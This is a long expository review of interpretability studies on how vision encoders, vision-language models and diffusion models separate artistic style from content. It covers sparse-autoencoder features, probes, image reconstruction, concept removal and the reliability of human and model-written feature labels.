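Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from late layers of CLIP and DINOv2 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025). One CLIP feature responded to photographs of car accidents, to crashed planes and to cartoons of collisions. The closest DINOv2 feature they could find didn't respond reliably to all of these pictures. Another CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A DINOv2 feature responded to the Brazilian pictures too, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

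Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns from captions to group things that look different but mean the same, and that DINOv2 has no captions to learn this from. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of features they inspected by hand. DINOv2 might represent crashes with several features together, or its SAE might have missed a crash feature, as SAEs often do with rare features. They did test some features by intervention. When they suppressed "blue feathers" in CLIP, a classifier changed its answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They describe no such test for the crash feature, so the claim that it ignores style is based only on which pictures activate it.

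Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *StyleDecoupler*, expect DINOv2 to suppress style and keep content because it is trained to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same image. They expect CLIP to keep whatever style a caption can describe. If so, removing DINOv2's representation of an image from CLIP's should leave the style.

Their method builds two vectors of length 1 for each image. The first, $s$, adds CLIP's encoding of the image to its encoding of a description of the style, written by GPT-4o. The second, $c$, does the same with DINOv2's encoding and a description of the content. If $q = s \cdot c$ is the similarity between them, the style vector is

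$$s - (1-q)\,q\,c,$$

rescaled to length 1. Before the subtraction, $s$ has a component of $q$ along the content vector. Afterwards it has $q - (1-q)q = q^2$. A similarity of 0.8 therefore leaves 0.64, and a similarity of 0.5 leaves 0.25. The method weakens content without removing it, which Jia and colleagues intend, because they want to keep some of the real correlation between style and content.

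They tested the vectors by retrieval on WikiArt paintings and on WeART, their own collection of 280,000 artworks. The table shows how often the first image retrieved matched the query's style.

| What represents the image | WikiArt | WeART |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| CLIP | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| CLIP with DINOv2 subtracted | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| CLIP with written descriptions | 62.1% | 68.5% |
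| CLIP with both | 63.6% | 70.3% |

CLIP is clearly better at this than DINOv2. But DINOv2 still found a match 40% of the time among more than 63,000 paintings, which suggests that it retains some information about style. The written descriptions also helped more than subtracting DINOv2 did on both collections.

Using DINOv2 as a record of pure content has a further problem. Jia and colleagues first had to align its outputs with CLIP's, partly by training it to match CLIP's encodings of captions. Captions mostly describe subjects, so the adapted DINOv2 may be a good guide to content because of the captions, regardless of its original training. With the original DINOv2, the full method scored only 55.3% on WikiArt, though this could simply mean that the two models' encodings weren't comparable.

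Another reason for doubt comes from the theory of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which an encoder drops what varies within its training pairs. Cropping and recolouring a photograph of an oil painting changes its palette, but both versions still show oil paint. Brushwork would then count as content, and training would not lead the encoder to discard it unless the changes also blurred the strokes.

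*Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, uses methods adapted from neuroscience to trace style and content through a vision-language model, in which a language model processes an image encoder's output. It finds that the encoder strongly preserves style while becoming more selective for content across its layers. The language pathways then amplify content and weaken style. Prompts can shift the balance slightly, but content stays dominant in the deeper layers.

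This seems to show that text makes models lose style, while Jia and colleagues argue that text is the reason CLIP keeps it. Both could be true, because training an encoder to match captions could help it keep style even if passing its output through a language model removes some of it.

### Present but outweighed

A model can have a feature that doesn't depend on style and still record style elsewhere in the same activations. If the first number in the made-up cat-and-dog classifier, which records the animal, were ten times larger, the Van Gogh cat would be at (10, 1), a photographed cat at (10, −1) and a Van Gogh dog at (−10, 1). The second number would still record style perfectly, and a probe that reads only that number would return the dog. But a search for the nearest image using both numbers would return the photographed cat, which is 2 away from the Van Gogh cat, while the Van Gogh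 dog is 20 away. That result could be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't record style.

The University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing* finds this pattern in real encoders. It redraws each of 1,000 photographs of objects in the style of each of 1,000 paintings, giving a million images. It then compares the images using the token that summarises each one, and checks whether an image's nearest neighbour has the same style.

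In the late layers, this happened less than 1% of the time. Picking at random among the 200 styles held out for testing would succeed about 0.5% of the time. The project then trained a linear probe that turns the token's 768 numbers into 256, and the score rose to about 88%. The test images used photographs or styles that were new to the probe, so it can't simply have memorised particular pictures.

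The pattern was the same for CLIP, for a classifier trained on labels, and for DINOv3 and MAE, which learn from images alone (MAE by filling in missing patches). This is evidence against the idea that image-only training removes style, at least for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It also removes most of the conflict with Stevens and colleagues, because CLIP's crash feature can have the same value for a news photograph and a cartoon while other directions record that one is a cartoon.

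Untreated encodings fail almost completely here, but DINOv2 reached 40% on WikiArt, probably because painters return to their favourite subjects. An encoder that matches ponds with ponds will often find another painting by Monet, and this counts as recognising style in the test. In the Toronto images, the same pond would be available in every style, so matching the subject does not help. The WikiArt scores therefore probably overstate how well both CLIP and DINOv2 represent style apart from subject.

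The Toronto project redrew a photograph by matching the mean and spread of each filter's responses in one layer of VGG to those of a painting. Like the Gram matrix, these statistics ignore position, so the probe recovered style in the sense of texture and colour, and may have captured little of how a painter arranges a scene.

The probe evidently still captured some content along with style. When it retrieved an image in the wrong style, that image was more likely to show the same kind of object as the query if the probe had more dimensions or read a deeper layer.

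### Rebuilding the picture

Researchers can also test what an encoder keeps by training a second network to reconstruct the image from the encoder's output. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) did this with 115,000 photographs in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. They used the encoder's output for every patch instead of a single summary of the image. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, this output is a 14 × 14 grid with 768 numbers at each position. That makes 150,528 numbers, the same as the number of colour values in the image, so the output is large enough to preserve the image's appearance, although the encoder doesn't have to use it that way.

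One study compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, to fill in hidden parts of images and to imitate its own outputs, a method related to DINOv2's. Images reconstructed from SigLIP2's features were closer to the originals at all four resolutions. SigLIP2's training data also covered more languages, so the extra tasks may not explain the whole difference. Across a wider set of encoders, image-based training again tended to give better reconstructions. These results seem to conflict with the assumption that learning from images alone destroys information about appearance.

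The reconstructions are weaker evidence about style because their closeness to the original images was measured with CLIP's or SigLIP2's own encodings. If content dominates those encodings, a reconstruction with the right objects but the wrong surface style could score well. The experiments with colour are more informative.

They swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs and looked for a single matrix $Q$ that turned the encoder's output for each original patch into its output for the recoloured one. Swapping colours twice restores the picture, so they required $Q$ to undo itself as well as to preserve lengths:

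$$Q^\top Q = I, \qquad QQ = I.$$

Applying $Q$ to SigLIP2's output for new photographs and rebuilding the images gave results that looked almost the same as swapping the colours in the pixels.

A matrix with these two properties leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the rest. For example, if a patch has two numbers, $r$ for red and $b$ for blue, swapping them leaves $r+b$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $r-b$. SigLIP2 seems to have directions like $r-b$, and reversing them changes the colours but not the objects. The researchers also fitted a matrix without the two requirements, and it still left most directions nearly unchanged or nearly reversed, so the structure seems to come from the encoder rather than from the requirements.

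Colour isn't wholly independent of content, though. Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a matrix that turned the output for greyscale photographs into the output for colour ones. It gave convincing colours to skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours are predictable, so it must have used information about what each patch showed.

### How a vision-language model names a style

A probe can find style information that a model never uses. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026), a team that included six art historians, studied what a vision-language model relies on when naming a style. Their main experiments used Qwen3 and 2,500 paintings and prints, divided equally between Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. Qwen3 chose the correct style from these five for 71% of the works. Some of its errors may be matters of opinion,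 since the historians agreed only moderately with WikiArt's labels (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.55).

The researchers had found that concepts taken from whole pictures were hard to interpret. A concept might collect many Northern Renaissance prints without showing why the model classified them that way. So they cut each picture into a 4 × 4 grid, asked the model to name the style of every patch, and recorded its activations as it began to answer. This gave 40,000 columns of numbers, one per patch, which they arranged in a matrix $Z$ and approximated as

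$$Z \approx UV, \qquad V \ge 0.$$

The 128 columns of $U$ are directions, which the paper calls concepts, and $V$ gives the strength of each concept in each patch. A penalty on $V$ keeps most strengths small, much as in an SAE. Discarding the weaker strengths left two or three active concepts per patch. For one crowded engraving that the model classified as Northern Renaissance, the concepts included surreal landscapes, dense crosshatching (a matter of form), and distressed figures among monsters (content).

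They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from the strengths of the concepts, and its accuracy reached 95% at the last layer. A linear probe should do well there, because a language model calculates its next word from its last layer by a nearly linear step. The probe was more useful for finding which concepts went with which style.

To test whether those concepts matter, the researchers took works the model had classified correctly and blurred the four patches most strongly linked to the correct style. For comparison, they blurred four random patches, or four random patches that excluded the linked ones. Blurring the linked patches reduced the probability of the correct style most, and the difference from random blurring was statistically significant in almost every case.

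This shows that the model depends on those parts of the picture, but not what it uses in them, because blurring a ship removes its outline, the brushwork and the ship itself. The random patches may also have contained more empty sky, so blurring them would have removed less. In a second, more specific test on single patches, the researchers subtracted one concept's direction from the activations and left the picture unchanged. The more strongly the probe had linked a concept to a style, the more removing that concept tended to lower the probability of the style (a rank correlation of −0.71). Together, the two tests are good evidence that the model uses these concepts.

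For each concept, three of the art historians then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the 24 patches that activated it most belonged together. Of the 128 concepts, 93 (73%) received a majority score of at least 3. That is a generous threshold, because a 3 only meant that the patches had some elements in common. Fewer than half of the concepts (60) scored 4 or 5.

One historian also sorted the concepts by what united them. Whole-picture concepts most often reflected a style and little else, but few patch concepts did. Concept 111 was an exception, because all its strongest patches came from Rococo works. But most of those patches showed details of women, so the concept could represent Rococo, women, or the way Rococo artists painted women. Most concepts mixed form, content and style to different degrees. For example, the historians described one as "hazy soft skies; loose impressionistic brushwork",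 which combines a subject with a technique.

The mixture might come from the art, since painters of hazy skies may tend to use loose brushwork. It might also come from the decomposition, because a penalty on strengths can favour one combined direction over two separate ones. Or the model might represent the subject and the technique as one thing. The study doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that experts looking at a concept often can't classify it as either style or content.

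In a second study, the historians looked at 50 artworks. They named the style of each, then rated three concepts without knowing which ones the model had linked to its answer and which the researchers had picked at random. They judged 13 of the 75 linked concepts to be absent from the artwork, compared with 70% of the random ones. They judged 22 of the 75 irrelevant to the style the model had named, compared with more than 90% of the random ones. So 53 of 75, or 71%, were at least somewhat relevant. (The paper's discussion gives 73%, which doesn't match its results.)

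The historians considered 22 linked concepts irrelevant to the style but only 13 absent from the artwork, so at least nine of the irrelevant concepts were visible. Some concepts were probably absent because the method chose patch concepts that usually accompany a certain kind of picture, and these occasionally weren't in the picture at hand.

The historians looked more closely at the cases that puzzled them. One concept consisted mainly of Gustave Doré's black-and-white illustrations for Dante. The model used it to classify Rossetti's painting *The Garland* as Romantic, although the painting differs from the prints in colour, medium and subject. It used the same concept when it wrongly classified Bruegel's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque.

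The model also relied on content more than the historians did. It linked trees and forests strongly to Romanticism, but the historians didn't when they saw that concept by itself, even though nature is important in much Romantic art. If Goodman is right that subject can be part of style, the model isn't wrong to use trees as a clue, but it may give them too much weight. This would fit the workshop paper's finding that language pathways favour content, since the concepts came from the language side of the model.

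### Style as whatever recurs

Researchers can use a generator to add style features to an image and look at the result. *LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) defines style as the part of a model's representation that persists across an artist's work while the subjects change. The team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 20,480 features on CLIP encodings of about five million images, more than half of them art.

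To describe an artist, they take 40 works and keep every feature that is active in at least 60% of them. The feature's average strength, counted only where it is active, goes into a list called a style profile. The profiles of Cézanne and Renoir share many features, but thick brushwork is stronger in Cézanne's. If $V$ is the profile, $W$ contains the features' directions and $E$ is the encoding of a photograph, then

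$$E' = E + \alpha V W$$

is a new encoding, which the generator Kandinsky 2.2 turns into a picture. The number $\alpha$ sets how strong the effect is.

The definition's reliability depends on the choice of works. With 40 works, a feature must be active in 24 to enter the profile, so if 24 of the 40 Monets show ponds, a feature for ponds will enter along with his brushwork. Goodman might accept the ponds, but the rule would also include the painter's signature, which Goodman rejects. Panda and colleagues say that the works must vary in subject, and they admit that some content still gets into the profiles. For example, Impressionist brushwork appears mostly in landscapes, gardens and parks, so an SAE gets few examples of one without the other.

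They compared their pictures with those from three other methods, using a style loss based on Gram matrices and a content loss based on VGG's activations. Their pictures were closer to the artist's style than those from InstantStyle, the best competitor on style loss (1.73 × 10⁻⁵ against 2.48 × 10⁻⁵), but further from the original photograph (a content loss of 35.0 against 22.9). The competitors used different generators, so the features may not explain the difference.

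A fairer comparison kept Kandinsky 2.2 and replaced the SAE with one trained on general images. The art-trained SAE did better on both losses, but its CLIP score for content was lower (0.26 versus 0.30). Training on art therefore seems to provide better features for style, but the results for content are mixed.

Panda and colleagues noticed that their method changes a picture's layout as well as its palette and texture. They suggest that changing the layout may capture more of an artist's style, which is close to what Schapiro and Wölfflin would say. But the style loss can't confirm this, because the Gram matrix doesn't record layout.

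When they lowered the threshold from 60% to 40%, the style loss fell to 1.55 × 10⁻⁵, and when they raised it to 80%, the loss rose to 2.40 × 10⁻⁵. Features that appear in only about half of an artist's works still contribute to what the loss measures as style. An artist may work in several styles, and a definition based on what nearly all the works share will miss some of them.

### Composition, detail and style in different blocks

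The LouvreSAE features act on a generator's input, but other researchers have looked for style and content inside the denoising network. In many diffusion models this network is a U-net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it in stages. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a U-net model that can generate an image in a single step. They trained SAEs on the changes that four of its blocks make to the activations. After switching features on and off, they described one block as handling composition, one detail and one style. People who worked with the model had already noticed the composition and style blocks.

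To measure the difference, the researchers took pairs of prompts from an existing image-editing benchmark. The prompts in each pair differed in one respect, for example with one asking for a cute little pig and the other for a cute little bunny. The researchers generated both pictures from the same noise, then generated the bunny again while adding features from the pig's region and subtracting some of the bunny's. A good edit makes the picture match the pig prompt better and changes little else. They tested 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit. Features from the detail block worked best for adding, deleting and changing objects, while features from the style block worked best for changing style, colour and background.

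The last item on that list fits the block's name poorly, because moving a bunny from a meadow to a beach changes the picture's content. The block seems to control something like the overall look of large areas, which includes much of what people call style. "Composition" is also an unclear name for a non-style block, because Wölfflin counted the arrangement of figures in depth as style. The experiment shows where an edit works best, but other blocks could also affect style.

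In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram found that what a layer appears to do depends on the images used to study it. They ran photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained SAEs at several points in its U-net. With photographs of pets, features at the coarsest point grouped animals by pose and position, such as dogs in profile or animals on a blanket. A later layer had features for particular breeds, and the next had features for textures such as grass.

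They repeated the experiment with Caltech-101, a set of images covering 101 kinds of object. This time the coarsest point had features for elephants and sailing ships, and the layer that had earlier distinguished breeds had features for sketches and white backgrounds.

Both experiments used the same generator. The pet images are all photographs, so an SAE trained on them is unlikely to learn a feature for sketches. Caltech-101 contains both photographs and sketches, and few categories as similar as two breeds of dog. The layer presumably carries information about both breed and medium, and the SAE learns features for whichever varies in its training images, so a researcher who used only the pet images would have concluded that the layer encodes content.

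Classifiers trained on the same activations give some support for the first result without relying on the SAE. They recognised the breed in 70.0% of the pet photographs from activations at the coarsest point and in 88.6% from those at the later layer, so information about breeds is easier to read from the later layer.

The division of composition, detail and style among blocks may also be specific to U-nets. In DiT, a diffusion model built from transformer blocks, the researchers found the most class-specific features in the middle. Unlike in the U-net, they found no features that grouped images by pose or composition. Newer generators such as FLUX also use transformers. Surkov and colleagues could steer FLUX with SAE features from one of its layers, but they didn't show that its blocks divide composition, detail and style.

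### Removing styles and removing objects

If a model keeps style and content apart, removing a feature for one should leave the other intact. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing a chosen style or object from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained their SAEs using 81,600 prompts, which combined every object with every style and also included each object without a style. Each object was therefore equally likely to appear in any style, which removes one common reason for an SAE to mix style and content.

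They gave every feature a score for the concept they wanted to remove. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on images with the concept, and $\mu'_i$ is its average on other images, the score is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j} - \frac{\mu'_i}{\sum_j \mu'_j}.$$

Suppose the concept is the cartoon style. A feature that makes up 5% of all activation on cartoons and 0.1% on other images scores 0.049. A feature for dark outlines that makes up 4% on cartoons and 3.8% on other images scores only 0.002. In the actual model, most features scored close to zero. The researchers multiplied the highest-scoring features by a negative number while the model generated a picture, which pushes the picture away from the concept.

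Interventions on styles and objects worked best in different attention blocks, but the two blocks were adjacent and in the same part of the U-net. Cywiński and Deja report state-of-the-art results on the benchmark. A later paper, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), compares methods for removing objects and shows what else these methods damage.

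| Method | Chosen object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

SalUn, which retrains selected weights of the generator and uses no SAE, removed objects about as well as SAeUron and left nearly every style recognisable. Removing an object with SAeUron made about a quarter of the styles unrecognisable, a larger share than of the other objects. SAeUron's object features seem to carry a good deal of style. Another possibility is that multiplying features by a negative number is a crude intervention that damages the whole picture, and style most of all.

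*SAEmnesia* (2025) attributes the mixing of objects and styles to the SAE's features. It argues that an SAE trained without labels may spread one concept over several features, so removing the concept means changing all of them. *SAEmnesia* trains its SAE with labels, and it kept 88.5% of styles while removing more of the chosen objects. The best method in the comparison, an SAE method called G-SAE with an added step called PER, removed 94.0% of the chosen objects and kept 95.9% of styles. These results suggest that much of the mixing came from the features and how the researchers edited them, and that Stable Diffusion itself separates objects and styles more than SAeUron's results imply.

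## Do feature-finding methods show the model's features or the observer's labels?

Much of the evidence about where image models represent style and content depends on labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides only a direction and a measure of how strongly each image activates it. A person or a language model then labels that feature, for example as "car crash" or "thick brushwork". The label determines whether the feature counts as surface style or as an underlying construct, so a labelling mistake can look like a discovery about the model.

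### From activation to label

Suppose researchers run 100,000 pictures through an encoder, record the activations and train an SAE with 10,000 features on them. For each picture, the SAE gives each feature a strength, and most of the strengths are zero. The researchers pick feature 4,017, sort the pictures by its strength and look at the top nine. All nine are Rococo paintings of women in pale pink and blue dresses, so the researchers label the feature "Rococo women".

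The feature might respond to women, pastel colours, Rococo or some combination of these. (Art historians had the same difficulty with concept 111 in a vision-language model.) Looking at the next ninety pictures may not help, because Rococo painters often painted women in pastel colours, so the three will keep appearing together.

How much we can rule out from the top-ranked pictures depends on the collection they come from. If it contains thousands of photographs of women and none rank highly, the feature probably doesn't respond to women alone. But if every picture in the collection is Rococo, the top nine will be Rococo whatever the feature responds to.

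A feature's label can also depend on how researchers rank the pictures. An encoder gives a strength for each patch, and the researchers have to combine these into one number per picture. Suppose the feature has a strength of 10 on four of one picture's 196 patches and zero elsewhere, while in another picture it has a strength of 1 on every patch. The first picture ranks higher by largest strength (10 to 1), but the second ranks higher by average strength (1 to about 0.2). Researchers could therefore label the same feature as a small object if they use the largest strength, or as an overall look if they use the average.

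### Crossing the three properties

To separate the three properties, researchers need pictures that have some of them without the others. Each property can be present or absent, which gives eight types of picture. The table shows invented mean activations for two features that would both have pastel Rococo women among their top images.

| Subject | Colours | Style | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
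| Woman | Pastel | Rococo | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Woman | Pastel | Other | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Woman | Dark | Rococo | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Woman | Dark | Other | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No woman | Pastel | Rococo | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| No woman | Pastel | Other | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| No woman | Dark | Rococo | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No woman | Dark | Other | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Feature A averages 7.25 on the four pastel types and 1.05 on the four dark ones, a difference of 6.2. The corresponding differences are 0.8 for women and 0.6 for Rococo. Feature A therefore mostly detects pastel colours, and the label "Rococo women" is wrong.

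The eight separate means show that feature B responds only when all three properties are present. The averages alone would suggest a moderate response to each property, since all three differences are about 1.9. Feature B might be a combination that the model itself uses, or the SAE might have merged three separate features, as in the "painted cat" example.

The number of pictures matters for small effects. If activations within each type have a standard deviation of 3 and there are 50 pictures of each type, every difference has a standard error of about 0.3. The effect of pastel colours is then about 20 times its standard error, but the effect of Rococo is only twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

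The test also requires defining Rococo without mentioning pastel colours, for example by its curved ornament and feathery brushwork. An art historian could reasonably object that the palette is part of the style. Image generators can easily produce the rarer types of picture, but one asked for a dark Rococo landscape might add pastel colours anyway, so people would have to check the pictures.

An intervention can then show whether a model uses the feature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model that names styles gives pastel Rococo paintings an average 80% probability of being Rococo. Subtracting feature A from its activations lowers this to 50%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size lowers it only to 79%. The model would be using a surface feature, pastel colours, as evidence for a construct, Rococo. If researchers boosted feature A in an image generator, a dark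 kitchen should turn pastel without a woman appearing in it.

### Edited birds and comparisons with chance

The test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* comes closest to this among tests on real encoders. The researchers used an image editor to make pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, for example by adding spots to a plain breast while keeping the bird's pose and background. They also made pairs of everyday scenes by removing all objects of one kind. People and an automatic classifier checked the results.

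They first used annotated photographs to find up to three SAE features that together best matched each attribute. Then they counted how often these features became active or inactive after an edit. Suppose the "spotted" features are active in 10% of pictures before the edit and 60% after, while the "plain" features go from 70% to 40%. The score is the first change minus the second, 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

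The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. By contrast, the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are, was nearly the same for both as for trained SAEs. A high average Monosemanticity Score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

For Top-k SAEs trained on the bird pictures, larger dictionaries improved matches to the annotations up to 2,048 entries, but the score on edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. One explanation is that a larger dictionary gives more chances for a feature to match an attribute by coincidence, and these matches fail when the picture is edited.

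The matching step relies on a list of attributes that people wrote, so it can't score a feature for anything missing from the list. For birds, the list covers the colours, shapes and patterns of body parts. The test can show whether a feature responds to "spotted breast", but not whether most of an encoder's features have names or whether any respond to artistic style.

Defenders of SAEs can point to another comparison with chance. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) looked for DINOv2 features that match whole categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each feature, the paper found the smallest WordNet category containing all the ImageNet classes that activate it. For 479 SAE features, those classes made up more than 99% of the category. Only 6 of an equal number of random directions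 met this threshold, and none of DINOv2's own neurons did.

In one late layer, 90 features each matched a complete group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Random directions are very unlikely to produce this, so the SAE must be finding structure in DINOv2. But the 479 features are only about 0.1% of the 491,520 examined. Their names are also uncertain, because photographs of whales have the sea in common as well as the animal. To separate the two, a crossed test would need to show a whale on a beach.

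### An early experiment with CLIP

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, followed features from activation to label to intervention. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 163,840 entries and was trained on CLIP's encodings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. About 58,000 entries were active on at least one image, including features for golden retrievers, two of something, image borders and stylistic effects.

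To show what a feature does, Daujotas added it to the encoding of a standard template image and had the generator Kandinsky 2.2 turn the result into a picture. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly sampled pictures clearly showed the change. Gemini, a language model, then labeled each feature from its top images and the picture of its effect. The reviewer rated 63% of 200 sampled labels as good or great.

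The gap between the two percentages suggests that finding a direction with a visible effect is easier than naming it. Some labels also reflected Gemini's judgement. One user found a feature that seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses. Gemini had labelled it "Harmful stereotypes", which describes an attitude to the pictures rather than anything in them.

Defenders of SAEs can fairly answer that most features passed both checks, and that a bad label doesn't make the direction bad. But only one reviewer rated the results, which is a weak check. The features were also set to 7.5 times the highest activation in the data, so the pictures show their effects at strengths that real images don't produce.

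### Do sparse autoencoders under-report style?

Daujotas's SAE explained 88% of the variance in CLIP's encodings, but its reconstructions often lost some aesthetic information, and pictures generated from them looked worse. Daujotas restored the pictures' quality by adding the lost part back to every edited encoding, but the SAE had no features to describe that part.

SAEs may be particularly likely to lose style because training penalises squared error, so leaving out a property that changes the activations only slightly adds little to the loss. In one version of the made-up cat-and-dog classifier, the animal sets the first number to 10 or −10 and the medium sets the second to 1 or −1. If all four kinds of picture are equally common, the animal accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance. An SAE that captured only the animal would still explain 99% of the variance. Real encoders may be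 similar, since the University of Toronto project found that content dominated their late layers, although a probe could recover style.

Olson and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained one classifier on DINOv2's output and another on SAE features of the same output, both using ordinary photographs. The SAE features slightly raised accuracy on pencil sketches, from 62.2% to 63.4%, but lowered it on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, from 75.2% to 66.3%. With CLIP, accuracy on artistic renditions fell by less than 2 points. The classifiers named objects rather than styles, so the drops show that the SAE lost something useful for recognising objects in art. The result for sketches makes it unlikely that every unfamiliar style causes a loss.

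Under-reporting of style may depend more on the training images than on the method itself, because both SAEs learned from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. Daujotas planned to train on more varied images to extract more features about style and beauty, and the later SAE that learned mainly from art did find features for brushwork. "Aesthetic information" could also mean sharpness or general attractiveness, and Daujotas didn't measure which properties were lost. Researchers could test this by training probes for style and content on the original activations and running them on the reconstructions. If accuracy fell much more for style, the SAE would be under-reporting it.

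Researchers can also miss style features if they examine only image patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a DINOv2 model with register tokens, which are extra lists of numbers that don't belong to any patch. Hundreds of features were active only on these tokens and responded to properties of the whole image, including lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Training an SAE only on patches would leave out those activations.

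Rules for choosing which features to test can have a similar effect. Before testing their explanations, Gu and colleagues removed features that were active on more than 0.1% of images, then those with more than 20% of their activation on the background. These rules make sense in a study of bird species and car models, but one of them would probably remove a feature for soft light or oil paint.

### Can people locate and name features?

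In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested labels with many people instead of relying on one reviewer. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers, two of them trained on labelled images, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it was active and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

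Older studies asked people which of two new images activates a feature more. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have told people almost nothing. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because they had worked out what the feature was not about. Gu and colleagues had a language model choose between two photographs, so its scores may be similarly inflated, though this matters less when comparing one kind of explanation with another.

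In the table, a location score of 50 means the click landed on a spot with average activation, and 100 means it landed on the strongest spot. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the regions where the feature is most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

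| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger transformer trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. A researcher who looks at a feature's top images and feels sure of the label may therefore be wrong. But the labels aren't arbitrary, even for DINOv2, because people located every model's features much better than chance and their descriptions were more plausible than mismatched ones.

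Features that were active in a small region were easier to understand. Across the six models, this concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location score and 0.99 with plausibility. This could put style features at a disadvantage, because a palette covers the whole picture and gives people no particular place to click. The study also used only patches and left out features active on more than 10% of them, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model. The researchers chose features that help to predict ImageNet labels, so the results are most informative about features of that kind.

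Models that group things into the same broad categories as people also tended to have features that were easier to locate and describe. A low naming score could therefore mean that the feature is incoherent or that people have no word for it. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have developed features that are useful but hard for people to understand.

### Labels written by language models

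An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers often have language models label them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested such labels by using them to predict activations. They cut images into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model write a caption for each square. A second model read the captions alongside a feature's activations and proposed a label. It then used that label and captions from other images to predict how active the feature would be in each square. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

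The captioning model was instructed to describe only texture, shapes and colours. The second model never saw the images, so a dog could be described to it only as brown fur and rounded shapes. Some of its labels still named objects, such as "branches" and "water", but the instructions must have biased the labels towards surface properties. If a study used such labels to count style and content features, the counts would partly reflect its own prompt.

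Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and image collection. The SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance in every case, but the average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These label scores also had little relation to the Monosemanticity Score or to whether the features' directions were nearly perpendicular. Doing well on these measures therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features can be described. In one case, shuffling the captions reduced the label score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions did carry information.

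The linear representation hypothesis, in the form they tested, holds that activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each of which matches a concept that people understand. The low scores count against the claim that the directions match such concepts, but they are a weak test of the whole hypothesis because two of the SAE designs were hardly sparse. The basic SAEs had about half of their entries active on each patch, and the Top-k SAEs had about a fifth. A third design had less than 1% active, and its scores averaged 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the basic design and 0.08 for Top-k. A defender of SAEs could reasonably say that the sparsest design did best, although Top-k did worst despite being sparser than the basic design.

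A low score may also come from a poor caption or a weak language model, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. In their user survey, people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62. But this estimate is based on 14 images and two features, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87.

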